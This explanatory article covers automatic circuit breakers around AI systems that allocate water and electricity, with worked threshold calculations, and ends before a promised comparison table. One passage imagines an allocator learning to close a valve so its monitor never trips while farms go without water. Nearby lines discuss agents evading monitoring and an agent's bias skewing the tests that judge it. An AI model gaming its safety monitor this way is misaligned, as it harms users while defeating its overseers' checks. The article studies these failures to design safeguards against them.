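# Automatic circuit breakers for AI systems that allocate water and power

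## What a circuit breaker does in a system that shares out water or power

An automatic circuit breaker pauses, limits or replaces an automated system when a measurement crosses a threshold set in advance. The most familiar kind is the switch in a household electricity panel that opens when too much current flows, before the wiring gets hot enough to start a fire. The same idea can protect people who depend on software for their water or electricity. A water utility may let a program choose how hard its pumps run each hour, and a grid operator may let a program choose which batteries discharge. Such a program is an *allocator*, an automated system, with or without machine learning, that decides who gets how much of a scarce resource.

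Machine-learning software derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An allocator that learned its rules this way may work well for years and then do something nobody expected. Any allocator that sends out hundreds of instructions at once can also do harm faster than operators can read the instructions. A separate device that can step in without waiting for a person is therefore appealing. Most experience with such devices comes from automation without machine learning, though, and whether its lessons apply to allocators that use machine learning has to be argued case by case.

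### The allocation loop

An allocator repeats four steps. It measures the state of the system, forecasts demand and supply, decides on an allocation, and actuates it, meaning that it operates the physical equipment, such as by opening a valve, starting a pump, or telling a battery to discharge. The equipment changes the state of the system, the sensors detect the change, and the loop starts again.

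The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's electricity grid, runs this loop around the clock in its control room. NESO's *Volta programme* describes how the control room holds the grid's frequency at 50 hertz by instructing generators and other providers to raise or lower what they produce or consume. Frequency is a useful measurement because it falls whenever demand exceeds supply. A water network runs a slower version of the loop, tracking tank levels instead of frequency and responding over hours rather than seconds.

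A fault can occur at any step and affect the later ones. If a stuck sensor reports that a tank is full, the allocator stops filling the tank. A pump may fail to start although the software has recorded it as running. The forecasting step is also vulnerable to *distribution shift*, in which conditions change and data from before deployment become a poor guide to what follows. For example, a demand model trained on ten mild summers has little relevant data for predicting demand in the first severe one.

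The breaker belongs outside this loop. It takes its own reading of some quantity and compares it with a set value. It can then block or cap the allocator's instructions before they reach the equipment, or hand the job to a *fallback*, the simpler rule, fixed schedule or human operator that allocates while the allocator is paused. The breaker works without information about how the allocator reached its decision, which is much of its appeal when the allocator is a neural network that nobody can fully interpret. Standards bodies have also taken up this arrangement. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report that covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

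### Constraints, alarms and stop buttons

Control rooms already contain several things that look like circuit breakers. The one engineers most easily mistake for a breaker is a constraint inside the optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan, usually the cheapest, that meets a list of conditions. Each condition is a constraint, such as "never let the tank fall below one fifth". Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a change of this type that NESO planned to introduce from April 2026, in which control-room engineers define the limits on a congested part of the network and the optimiser compares prices and technical parameters within them.

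A constraint applies to the plan, and the plan is only as good as the measurements and forecasts behind it. An optimiser given a demand forecast that is 30% too low will produce a schedule that respects every limit on paper while the real tank runs dry. Learned allocators can also violate safety limits once in service. *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling*, by Islam, Yao and colleagues, reports this problem in pump schedulers built with deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. These schedulers cut costs effectively but can still breach limits such as minimum and maximum tank levels, even when their training explicitly took safety into account. A breaker on the same tank would measure the actual level and act on that, whatever the scheduler had planned.

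An alarm also reads the actual level, but it only alerts people, who must notice it, believe it and do the right thing in time. The fullest official treatment of AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment.) It warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI can generate false alarms, which distract operators and lead them into further mistakes.

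A manual stop button works only if a person presses it, whereas a circuit breaker is automatic. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing large networks of AI agents, defines circuit breakers as automated measures that halt or slow agents when monitored risk crosses a threshold. It separately calls for interruptibility, a standard way for authorised overseers to stop an agent safely. The two overlap a little, because the proposal would also give some stopping powers to automated oversight systems that can react faster than people. A useful test for telling a breaker from other safeguards is what happens when nobody in the control room is watching. By then a constraint has already failed to help, an alarm only rings, and a stop button does nothing, but a breaker still halts or slows the system.

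### Where the idea comes from

The electrical breaker improved on the fuse, a strip of metal that melts when the current gets too high and then has to be replaced. A breaker also cuts the circuit, but it can be closed again afterwards, which is called a *reset*. For an allocator, a reset means giving it back control after a trip.

Factories and power plants extended the circuit breaker's principle from electric current to any dangerous condition. An *interlock* is a safeguard that blocks or stops an action when a safety condition is not met. For example, a press will not close while its guard is open, and a pump will not start while its inlet valve is shut. A circuit breaker on an AI allocator is an interlock fitted to a system that makes decisions rather than to a machine.

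Grid engineers then applied the idea to whole districts. When the grid's frequency falls too far, relays carry out *load shedding*, deliberately disconnecting some electricity users to keep the rest of the grid running. The relays contain no machine learning, but they already determine automatically who loses power. Grid operators also need much of the equipment on the grid to do the opposite and stay connected through a brief disturbance, which is called *ride-through*. If a thousand devices all disconnect at the first flicker to protect themselves, they can turn a small disturbance into a blackout.

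After the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges adopted the name "circuit breaker" for rules that halt trading when prices fall steeply. Programmers also use it for a routine that stops calling a service that keeps failing. The AI version borrows from both. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* describes a system that continuously tracks a deployed model's accuracy, response times, inputs and outputs. When one of these passes a safety threshold, the system automatically throttles requests, degrades the service, shuts it down or switches to a backup. One of the paper's examples, a recommendation engine that falls back on simpler algorithms when the complex model starts to malfunction, is close to what a utility would want.

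Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose tiers. Their breaker might begin by raising transaction costs or limiting the request rate of a few fast-moving agents, and at the top of the scale it would pause all non-essential activity across the system. Full operation would resume once the anomaly had a diagnosis and, if necessary, somebody had contained it. They address future networks of agents trading with one another in a controlled environment, so the paper is a design to argue about and no evidence that such breakers work. (Some researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a training method that interrupts harmful representations inside a language model. That method has no external measurement and no fallback, and it is a different thing.)

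### Software that already allocates

Published accounts suggest that AI controls very little of the world's water and power, at least at the level where a decision could leave someone without enough. However, utilities do not publish everything, and vendors have reasons to make a system sound more autonomous than it is.

British battery dispatch is the best-documented case. On December 12, 2023 the grid operator, then named National Grid ESO, launched its Open Balancing Platform. In the platform's bulk dispatch function, an optimiser assembles a set of instructions that together meet a large need, and the set goes to many batteries and small generators at once. Control-room engineers had previously done all of this by hand, according to Modo Energy, a research firm that follows the battery market. A National Grid ESO slide shows the pace rising from two or three instructions a minute to 300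 instructions several times an hour. At the old rate, a batch of 300 would have taken 100 to 150 minutes. Engineers still send the batch, as Latief (2023) reported at the launch in *National Grid ESO launches Open Balancing Platform*, but they cannot weigh 300 instructions one at a time at that speed.

Almost at once, the software incorrectly dispatched small actions at prices as high as £99,000 per megawatt-hour. The operator re-introduced bulk dispatch for batteries only after dealing with the fault. A breaker that checked the price of every outgoing instruction could have held such a batch back. Its price limit would have needed to be set carefully, because the operator sometimes has to buy very expensive power in a real shortage.

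The British optimiser picks which batteries to use, but it works from prices and technical parameters, and the operator's descriptions do not present it as a learned model. National Grid ESO's plans included machine learning one step earlier in the loop, in a competition on errors in short-term forecasts and on how batteries charge and discharge. The safeguard is mostly people. A 2026 NESO overview of the platform lists manual instructions and constraint management alongside bulk dispatch. Control room engineers also fairly often choose a more expensive source when a battery could have done the job for less. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the rate at which they do this, called the skip rate, fell from an average of 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. Some skips are unavoidable, since engineers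 must consider network conditions and whether a battery is available.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, surveys uses of machine learning in grid operation and planning. It describes learned models that support real-time operation with forecasts, insights and recommendations. These help operators make faster and better-informed decisions, and the safeguard is that the operators still make them.

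In January 2026 the water board in Bengaluru, India, announced IPUMPNET, an AI-based monitoring and optimisation system for 78 pumping stations, which it expected to save nearly 400 million rupees a year in electricity. The achievements reported in Deccan Herald's *BWSSB AI Water Pumping* are diagnostic. The system found pumps that drew more power than the set limits, and the board began replacing inefficient ones. A Kannada-language report from the same month by the news outlet ETV Bharat describes one component that forecasts demand and faults, alerts pump operators and suggests remedies, and another for automatic and remote control of the pumps. The product can apparently act on its own, but it is unclear whether Bengaluru lets it do so, and the board's statement in Deccan Herald mentions no safeguard.

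Machine-learning software that adjusts equipment directly is on sale. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes RLTune, a 2026 product that makes control decisions itself within a treatment plant, continuously tuning chemical dosing, pumping and aeration in real time. As a safeguard, operators keep manual control, which counts as a stop button under the test above. The article is a launch announcement, so it is weak evidence of how any particular utility runs the software.

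Autodesk Research's *Revolutionizing Water Management* proposes a more cautious scheme for water distribution. Its software would compare learned pump settings with a baseline schedule, recommend the better one, and phase in the learned settings gradually. That comparison is the closest these water examples come to an automatic safeguard, but it only screens a schedule before use and would not respond if a main burst while a good schedule was running. Much of the research behind such schemes has not been tested on a live network. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022), which built a test environment from three years of records from a human-operated water facility, notes that reinforcement-learning research relies mainly on virtual settings such as games and control simulators.

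Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners lists mostly modest uses for AI near physical equipment: spotting anomalies, predicting maintenance, and giving operators recommendations. The exceptions are local controllers that run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing. The agencies advise owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, to keep mechanisms that revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems. Such a threshold is effectively a circuit breaker, but the guidance gives no method for choosing its value.

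Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for jobs such as balancing load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, but they still want predefined safety limits and a fallback. For service restoration and other high-consequence decisions, they want a person to approve each action beforehand. An allocator that sets flows once an hour falls between these two cases. An operator has time to step in, but may well have stopped checking after months of good schedules.

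### A hypothetical utility

A hypothetical utility has gone further than most real ones by letting an AI set the flow of water into a tank every hour. The tank has 3,000 cubic metres of usable storage and serves a town, a hospital and a group of farms. The AI has learned from past records when demand rises and when pumping is cheap. The utility used to fill the tank on a fixed timetable, which still works but costs more.

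Write $V_t$ for the usable volume in the tank at the start of hour $t$, $q_t$ for the inflow that the AI chooses and $d_t$ for what the three users draw, all in cubic metres. Then, as long as the tank neither empties nor overflows,

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + q_t - d_t$$

If the users draw 250 cubic metres an hour more than the AI sends in, a full tank lasts 12 hours and a half-full one lasts six. The AI controls only the inflow $q_t$ and has to predict the demand $d_t$. If a heatwave makes every farm irrigate at once, the prediction can be wrong for many hours in a row. A low tank also harms some of the three users more than others, because a farm can often delay watering for a day while a hospital can delay very little of its water use.

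A breaker for this utility has four parts.

1. The *indicator* is the measured quantity that the breaker watches. Tank volume is the obvious candidate.
2. The trip rule says when the breaker acts. At its core is a *threshold*, the value of the indicator at which the breaker acts, and the moment it acts is the *trip*. The rule can err in two directions. A *false trip* happens when nothing dangerous was going on, say because a sensor dropped out for a minute. A *missed trip* is the absence of a trip although the danger was present. Raising the line on tank volume makes missed trips rarer and false trips more common, since the breaker then acts on levels that the tank would have recovered from by itself.
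3. The action is whatever the breaker does to the allocator. It might impose a minimum inflow on the AI, or take the AI out of the loop and put the old timetable back in charge.
4. The reset settles who or what returns control to the AI, and on what evidence. A tank that has refilled is poor evidence by itself, because the timetable refilled it and the AI's forecast may be as wrong as before.

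## Choosing what to monitor

Tank volume is an obvious indicator for the hypothetical utility to monitor, but it would miss some failures. The tank could be full while a closed valve kept the hospital dry. A gauge that read too high could give both the AI and the breaker a false reading, and the tank would then run down without tripping the breaker. The utility can also take measurements from the AI's instructions, the water users, and the data the AI receives.

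### Four families of indicator

Measurements of the physical state, such as tank level, pressure, frequency and voltage, respond to a shortage whatever its cause. A burst main, a failed pump and a bad forecast all lower the tank level. The delay before the warning depends mostly on how much the system stores. A power grid stores very little energy, so its frequency begins to fall almost as soon as a large generator fails. At the utility, where a deficit of 250 cubic metres an hour empties a full tank in 12 hours, a breaker set to trip when 1,000 cubic metres remain would do so after eight hours.

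Physical measurements often reveal little about who is short of water or power. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so it shows an imbalance but not which town is losing power. Pressure and voltage vary by location, but this helps only where there is a sensor nearby. Typically just 3–7% of the junctions in a water network have pressure sensors, according to *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (Melnikov, Dorofieiev and colleagues, 2025). Pressure also drops whenever consumption rises, so a low reading that would be alarming at 3 a.m. may be normal at breakfast time.

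The allocator's behaviour gives an earlier sign of a bad decision, because the breaker can read an instruction before any equipment moves. At the hypothetical utility, the breaker could compare the inflow $q_t$ that the AI orders with the previous hour's inflow and with $b_t$, the inflow that the old timetable would have ordered. It would trip if

$$|q_t - q_{t-1}| > A \quad \text{or} \quad |q_t - b_t| > B$$

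where $A$ and $B$ are limits in cubic metres an hour. Among groups of AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for rapid increases in the frequency of transactions and for one group taking an abnormal share of the resources. They also suggest following trends where a change may be too gradual to have a clear starting point. For the utility, that could mean plotting the average gap between the AI and the timetable over several months.

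Disagreement with a simple model doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The utility bought the AI because it departs from the timetable, and on the first day of a heatwave a large departure may be the right decision. These indicators also miss an allocator that gets worse gradually, or one that makes the same mistake as the simple model.

Outcomes for users, such as unmet demand, are closest to what the utility cares about, and they can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. But by the time they show a problem, somebody has usually gone short already. Unmet demand is also hard to measure, because a meter records only the water that a household received. It reads zero both when the supply fails and when the family is on holiday, so the utility has to estimate how much people would have used.

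Complaints can be monitored without a sensor. Electricity Forum's *Bad gauge measured water level too high* describes a lake run by the power company Duke Energy, where a resident wrote to a newspaper that about two feet of water seemed to be missing. Duke first said that visual inspections had found nothing wrong. It then discovered that the gauge at the dam was broken and that its website had apparently been showing levels above the target in error. But complaints don't reflect all users equally, because a hospital's engineer will phone at once, while a tenant may not know whom to call.

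Checks on the inputs can trip the breaker before the allocator has decided anything. The easiest faults to catch are missing readings. Implausible ones need a comparison, and the utility's water balance provides it. If $V_t$ is the measured volume and $d_t$ the metered draw, the quantity

$$|V_{t+1} - V_t - q_t + d_t|$$

should stay close to zero, and a large value means that at least one measurement is wrong or that water is escaping. The breaker can also look for unfamiliar inputs, such as a combination of heat and demand that never occurred in the training data, although detectors of this kind have weaknesses of their own. Input checks give no warning when the allocator makes a bad decision from good data. They can also miss a reading that is wrong but plausible.

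### Why the breaker needs its own sensor

In 2006, the US Army Corps of Engineers drained part of Lake Lanier, a reservoir it operates in the US state of Georgia, because the lake's level gauge gave a plausible but wrong reading. People allocated the water by following written rules, without machine learning. During maintenance, the Corps had replaced the gauge's encoder, which converts the movement of a float and pulley into an electronic signal. According to Brigadier General Michael Walsh's testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-1070*, the manufacturer assumed that the Corps had also replaced the pulley, and recommended a scaling factor that didn't suit the old one. Nobody noticed the error at first because the lake's level was fairly steady.

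In mid-April the Corps began releasing water for needs downstream. It used the gauge to calculate the lake's inflow, and its rules called for releasing about as much as came in. Because the gauge understated the lake's drop, the calculated inflow was too high and the operators released too much. The lake then fell further, and the gauge understated that drop too. AccessWDUN's *Lake Lanier lower originally thought* (2006) reproduces the Corps' press release, which gives a reported level of 1,067.62 feet and an actual level of 1,065.72 feet. In 52 days the lake had lost 1.9 feet, or about 22 billion gallons, to the error.

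A breaker connected to that gauge would not have helped, however carefully the Corps had chosen its threshold. The breaker needs a sensor that doesn't share the allocator's faults, and a second instrument may not be enough. If the Corps had installed two identical gauges and used the same scaling factor for both, they would have agreed with each other and both been wrong. Independence has to extend to the calibration, the power supply and the data link. (Several sensors can also vote on the true value, an arrangement with its own ways of failing.)

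Walsh told the U.S. Senate hearing that none of the lakes in his region had redundant gauges and that he had since ordered them for every lake. At Lanier, staff now had to check the level by hand twice a week, dropping a line down the gauge's pipe. The Corps also put up a scale outside the dam that passing drivers could read. The hand check is crude, but it shares almost nothing with the electronic gauge.

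Alabama Public Radio's *Faulty Gauge Cost GA Water* (2006) notes that Georgia officials had spent the year complaining about excessive releases. On May 5, six weeks before the Corps found the gauge fault, the state sent the Corps a warning with data. But Georgia was objecting to the operating plan and did not know the gauge was wrong. Walsh attributed only about two feet of a seven-foot shortfall to the gauge. The complaints were therefore a reason to investigate, but they would have been a poor trigger for any particular repair.

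### Detecting faulty and falsified readings

Software can sometimes find a bad sensor by comparing it with its neighbours. Melnikov and colleagues tested a method on L-Town, a simulated water network with 782 junctions, about 10,000 consumers and 33 pressure sensors. Checking each sensor separately produces too many false alarms. If each of $s$ independent sensors has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

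$$1 - (1-p)^s$$

which for 33 sensors at 5% each comes to 82%. The usual correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of sensors. But pressure sensors in the same area rise and fall together, so the correction is too strict and the system misses small leaks.

Their method combines all the readings into one number, called Hotelling's $T^2$:

$$T^2 = \mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbf{S}^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}$$

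Here $\mathbf{r}$ lists how far each sensor's current reading is from its normal average, and $\mathbf{S}$ describes how the readings usually vary together. $T^2$ rises only a little when readings drop at every sensor in the morning rush, but it rises a lot when one sensor's reading drops while its neighbours stay steady. In 100 simulated runs with random variation in demand, this indicator's false alarm rate was close to the intended 5%.

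A leak and a faulty sensor can both produce a high $T^2$. In one comparison, an error of two centimetres of water pressure at a single sensor gave about the same $T^2$ as a nearby leak of 1.9 cubic metres an hour. But the faulty sensor accounted for most of the total by itself, while the leak affected the sensors around it. A breaker could use this difference to avoid cutting supply when a sensor only needs repair. This requires neighbouring sensors, so it would not have worked at Lake Lanier, which had one gauge.

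The method found 16 of the 23 leaks in the benchmark's second year, with one false alarm. In the largest area, it found all seven sudden leaks within 8 to 17 hours, but only four of the nine gradual ones, which took 6 to 21 days to find. A gradual fault is hard to detect because it stays close to normal for a long time, which was also the difficulty at Lanier.

Deliberate falsification is harder to detect because an attacker can change many readings so that they agree. Grid operators estimate the state of the network $\mathbf{x}$, such as the voltage angles at its junctions, from measurements $\mathbf{z}$ that should satisfy $\mathbf{z} \approx \mathbf{H}\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{H}$ describes the network. Their software finds the best-fitting estimate $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and raises an alarm if the leftover error $\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{H}\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is large. An attacker who adds $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{c}$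 to the measurements shifts the estimate by $\mathbf{c}$ but leaves the error unchanged. An allocator could then send power to the wrong places without triggering the alarm.

*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) addresses attackers who use data to learn how to imitate valid measurements. Its detector adds constraints from the closed loops in the grid's layout. In simulations on standard test grids with 14 to 118 junctions, these constraints separated normal from falsified data better than purely data-driven detection did. They should help most against an attacker with imperfect knowledge of the grid, since one who knew $\mathbf{H}$ exactly could satisfy them too.

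*Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) tried to recover a usable estimate despite the false data. On test grids of 30 to more than 3,000 junctions, with both random errors and targeted attacks, the method cut the estimation error under attack by over 70%. On a laptop, it took less than a minute per time step for a grid of 2,383 junctions. All three studies used simulated networks, so their error rates may not carry over to a utility with old sensors and incomplete maps.

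### Acting before the harm

A minute of computing is nothing to an allocator that sets flows once an hour, but it is far too long when a grid's frequency is falling. Write $T_{\text{reach}}$ for the time from the start of a fault until the indicator reaches the threshold, $T_{\text{confirm}}$ for the time that the breaker spends checking that the reading is real, and $T_{\text{act}}$ for the time from the trip until the fallback takes effect. If serious harm begins $T_{\text{harm}}$ after the fault starts, the breaker prevents it only if

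$$T_{\text{reach}} + T_{\text{confirm}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose an allocator wrongly stops a large group of batteries from discharging, and the grid's frequency falls from 50 hertz at half a hertz per second. If load shedding starts at 49 hertz, $T_{\text{harm}}$ is two seconds. The frequency reaches a breaker's threshold of 49.5 hertz after 1 second. The breaker then takes 0.3 seconds to confirm the reading and 0.5 seconds to restart the batteries, so it finishes at 1.8 seconds, 0.2 seconds before load shedding would start.

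If the allocator stops more batteries and the frequency falls twice as fast, $T_{\text{harm}}$ shrinks to one second. The frequency then reaches the threshold after 0.5 seconds, but confirmation and action still take 0.8 seconds, so the breaker takes 1.3 seconds in total and is too late. A breaker that monitored the allocator's instructions could act in about 0.8 seconds because it wouldn't have to wait for the frequency to fall. The choice of indicator alone can therefore determine whether the breaker works.

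The Lanier error leaves much more time to respond. The lake lost 1.9 feet in 52 days, or about 0.44 inches a day. If a loss of six inches had counted as serious harm (an assumption for the example), $T_{\text{harm}}$ would have been about 14 days, and the Corps took 52. Suppose staff check the level by hand twice a week and correct the gauge when the two readings differ by two inches. The difference reaches two inches after about 4.6 days, the next hand reading is at most four days later, and the correction might take a day. The whole process would take less than ten days and would not need fast electronics.

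Organisations also add delays. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses the safeguards around AI coding agents inside a typical AI company. It describes how a correct command to stop an agent can fail because the warning waits in a queue or the decision procedure takes too long. The analysis is based on public documents rather than operating records, so it identifies possible delays but does not measure them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, includes the time from detection to containment among its five criteria for judging whether such a system is safe to deploy.

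Lengthening $T_{\text{confirm}}$ can reduce false trips, but it also delays detection. The leak detector of Melnikov and colleagues smoothed its indicator over 12 hours, which partly explains why it took 8 hours or more to find even sudden leaks. That delay may be acceptable for a leak, but a hospital's supply could fail in that time.

### An average that hides a district

An indicator can be accurate and fast and still miss serious harm because it adds everyone together. Suppose that a breaker watches the system-wide shortfall, the share of total demand that goes unmet, and trips at 5%. One district accounts for 5% of demand and loses 40% of its supply, while everyone else gets all the water they want. The shortfall is

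$$0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.02$$

or 2%, and the breaker never trips. Even if the district lost every drop, the total would only just reach 5%.

Measuring each district separately would address this problem but make false trips more likely. Suppose there are 20 districts of equal size. Each reading then gives 20 chances of a false trip, and a single district's figures also fluctuate more than the total does. When nothing is wrong, each district's measured shortfall varies around zero with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the total is only $4/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.9 points. Under these assumptions, the possible rules compare as follows.

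| Trip rule | One district loses 40% | One district loses 15% | Chance of a false trip at each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall above 5% | Almost never trips | Almost never trips | Under 1 in 10 million |
| Any district above 5% | Trips | Trips | 89% |
| Any district above 5% twice in a row | Trips one reading later | Trips one reading later | 20% |
| Any district above 20% | Trips | Trips at about one reading in ten | About 1 in 170,000 |

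Giving every district the threshold designed for the total would make the breaker useless, because it would trip nearly every hour. A separate threshold at 20% catches the severe loss with almost no false trips, but it is slow to catch smaller losses. With hourly readings, a loss of 15% would take nine or ten hours on average to trip the breaker, and a loss of 5% could go undetected for months. Waiting for a second reading is of limited help and uses up time that the latency condition may not allow. Results on real data would probably be worse than these figures, since a heatwave raises demand in every district at once and the errors no longer cancel out in the total.

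A district's figure is also an average. If a hospital that uses 2% of its district's water lost its entire supply, the figure would fall by only two percentage points. The utility therefore needs a separate indicator for any user who would be harmed quickly by losing water, however little that user takes.

### When the allocator aims at the indicator

The utility wants people to have water when they need it, and tank level, pressure and complaint counts are proxies for that goal. A proxy is useful only as long as it tracks the goal. If the allocator is scored on a proxy, it may find an easy way to improve the score that leaves people worse off.

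Suppose the utility lets its AI control the outlet valves as well as the inflow, and lowers the AI's score every time the breaker trips on low volume. The AI can keep the volume up by sending more water in or by letting less out. Pumping in more water costs money, while closing a valve costs almost nothing, so the AI will tend to learn through trial and error to close the valve. The tank stays full and the breaker never trips, but the farms get too little water. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. A breaker that monitors complaints could fail in the same way if the AI learned to cut supply to people who seldom complain.

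One defence is to pair indicators that move in opposite directions when the AI takes a shortcut. For example, closing the valve raises the tank level but lowers the readings on the farms' own meters. The utility can also leave the breaker's indicators out of the AI's score. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and withhold the details of monitoring from the agents, so that the agents can't adjust their behaviour to evade it.

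A stand-in can also become less useful without any score showing it. Carlucci and colleagues describe how code written by an AI agent could gradually fill the tests and records that reviewers use to judge its later work. If the agent has a consistent bias, that bias becomes part of the standard for normal behaviour. They have not confirmed that this happens in practice, but a utility could easily create the same problem by recalculating the normal inflow each month from recent records. A slow drift in the AI's decisions would then shift the baseline too, and the measured disagreement would stay small. Comparing the AI with the old timetable avoids this, although the timetable becomes a worse guide as the town grows.

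## How a trip threshold is calculated

No threshold can eliminate both false and missed trips if safe and dangerous hours sometimes produce the same reading. The utility has to decide how many false trips it would accept to prevent one missed trip, and can then calculate the threshold. Most methods for calculating thresholds come from factory quality control and nuclear engineering, where the automation contains no machine learning.

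### Weighing the two errors

Suppose the breaker measures how far the past hour's demand exceeded the AI's forecast. In safe hours, this error has a standard deviation of 50 cubic metres. Let $x$ be the error divided by 50 cubic metres, so $x = 2$ means that users drew 100 cubic metres more than forecast. In safe hours, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In dangerous hours, such as during a heatwave when every farm irrigates, the mean rises to 3. A fraction $p$ of all hours are dangerous. Each false trip costs $C_F$, mainly the extra expense of running the old timetable, and each missed trip costs $C_M$.

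Let $f_0(x)$ and $f_1(x)$ be the heights of the two normal curves at $x$, for safe and dangerous hours. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after a reading of $x$ is

$$P = \frac{p\,f_1(x)}{p\,f_1(x) + (1-p)\,f_0(x)}$$

A trip wastes $C_F$ if the hour is safe, which has probability $1-P$. Doing nothing costs $C_M$ if the hour is dangerous, which has probability $P$. Tripping is therefore cheaper on average when $P\,C_M > (1-P)\,C_F$. Substituting for $P$ and rearranging gives the rule

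$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} > \frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}$$

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the reading is in a dangerous hour than in a safe one. For these two curves, it equals $e^{3x-4.5}$.

Let $p = 0.001$, or nearly nine dangerous hours a year, and suppose a missed trip is 50 times as bad as a false one, so that $C_F = 1$ and $C_M = 50$. The right-hand side is $0.999/0.05$, or about 20. Taking logarithms gives $3x - 4.5 > 2.99$, so the breaker should trip when $x$ exceeds about 2.50, which is 125 cubic metres above the forecast.

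Safe hours exceed that threshold 0.62% of the time, causing about 55 false trips a year. The breaker misses 31% of dangerous hours and catches about six a year, so only about one trip in ten is genuine.

Despite these errors, no other threshold on this indicator would result in smaller losses. False trips account for losses of 55 a year and missed dangerous hours for about 135, a total of 190, compared with 438 if there were no breaker. A threshold of 1.5, halfway between the two means, would miss only 7% of dangerous hours, but it would trip falsely 585 times a year and raise total losses to 614, more than with no breaker.

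Most trips are false because safe hours outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. Even a reading of 3, the average for a dangerous hour, means only an 8% probability of danger. With these costs, a trip is worthwhile once that probability exceeds $C_F/(C_F + C_M)$, which is 1 in 51. The calculation doesn't include how operators will feel about a breaker that interrupts them unnecessarily once a week.

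The threshold depends heavily on the value that the utility puts on a missed trip:

| Cost of a missed trip ($C_F = 1$) | Threshold | False trips a year | Dangerous hours missed | Share of trips that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.03 | 11 | 51% | 29% |
| 50 | 2.50 | 55 | 31% | 10% |
| 500 | 1.73 | 365 | 10% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 1,468 | 2% | 0.6% |

Each tenfold increase in $C_M$ lowers the threshold by about 0.77. A tenfold increase in $p$ has almost the same effect, because the rule contains their product. Misjudging how often heatwaves occur can therefore move the threshold as much as misjudging the value of the hospital's water.

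$C_M$ should include only the harm that a trip would prevent. If the old timetable would leave the hospital as short of water as the AI would, switching to it prevents no harm, and no threshold on this breaker is worth having. The utility therefore has to know how its fallback would perform in a heatwave before it can calculate the threshold.

### Rules that use several readings

The cost rule above evaluates each hour separately, but a heatwave lasts for days. Three fairly high readings in a row can be better evidence of danger than one very high reading, and several kinds of trip rule use this fact.

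A *persistence delay* makes the breaker wait until the indicator has stayed over the line for a set number of readings. If a safe reading exceeds the line with probability $q$ and the readings are independent, the average wait for two in a row is

$$\frac{1+q}{q^2}$$

With a line at 2.0, $q$ is about 0.023. A breaker that acts on single readings would then trip falsely every 44 hours on average, and one that waits for two in a row about every 2,000 hours. The utility can lower the line somewhat and still have fewer false trips than with single readings. A *counting rule* trips the breaker when, for example, two of the last three readings are over the line, so one ordinary reading in the middle of a heatwave doesn't restart the count. Neither rule can trip the breaker on the first reading, however extreme, and the extra wait adds to the confirmation time, $T_{\text{confirm}}$.

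A *rate-of-change trigger* responds to how fast the indicator is changing. A tank with 1,500 cubic metres left will last 15 hours if it loses 100 an hour but only three if it loses 500, and a trigger on the rate of loss distinguishes the two cases sooner than one on the level. However, measured rates are noisy. If each reading of the tank gauge has a random error with a standard deviation of 30 cubic metres, the difference between two readings has an error of $30\sqrt{2}$, or about 42. If the readings are an hour apart, the error in the rate is 42 cubic metres an hour, which is tolerable. If they are a minute apart, it is about 2,500 cubic metres an hour, which makes the trigger useless. A longer interval reduces the noise but again adds delay.

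The *cumulative sum*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence over however many readings it takes. It starts at zero and is updated with each new reading $x_t$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The breaker trips when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting $k$ makes the sum drift downward in safe hours. The floor at zero stops a quiet month from building up a large negative balance that a heatwave would have to cancel before the breaker could trip. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best $k$ is half the shift to be detected, so $k$ is 1.5 for the utility. Then $x_t - k$ is one third of the log-likelihood ratio from the cost rule, $3x_t - 4.5$, so the cumulative sum uses the same evidence as that rule but accumulates it from hour to hour.

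Suppose $h$ is 1.71 and the AI underestimates demand for three hours, with readings of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1. The sum rises to 0.5, then 1.2, then 1.8, and the breaker trips in the third hour. With the single-reading threshold of 2.50, the breaker would not have tripped in any of the three hours.

The table below compares the rules at the same false-trip rate of about one per 1,000 hours, or roughly nine a year. The limits $h$ are from Bourazas, and the readings are assumed to be independent.

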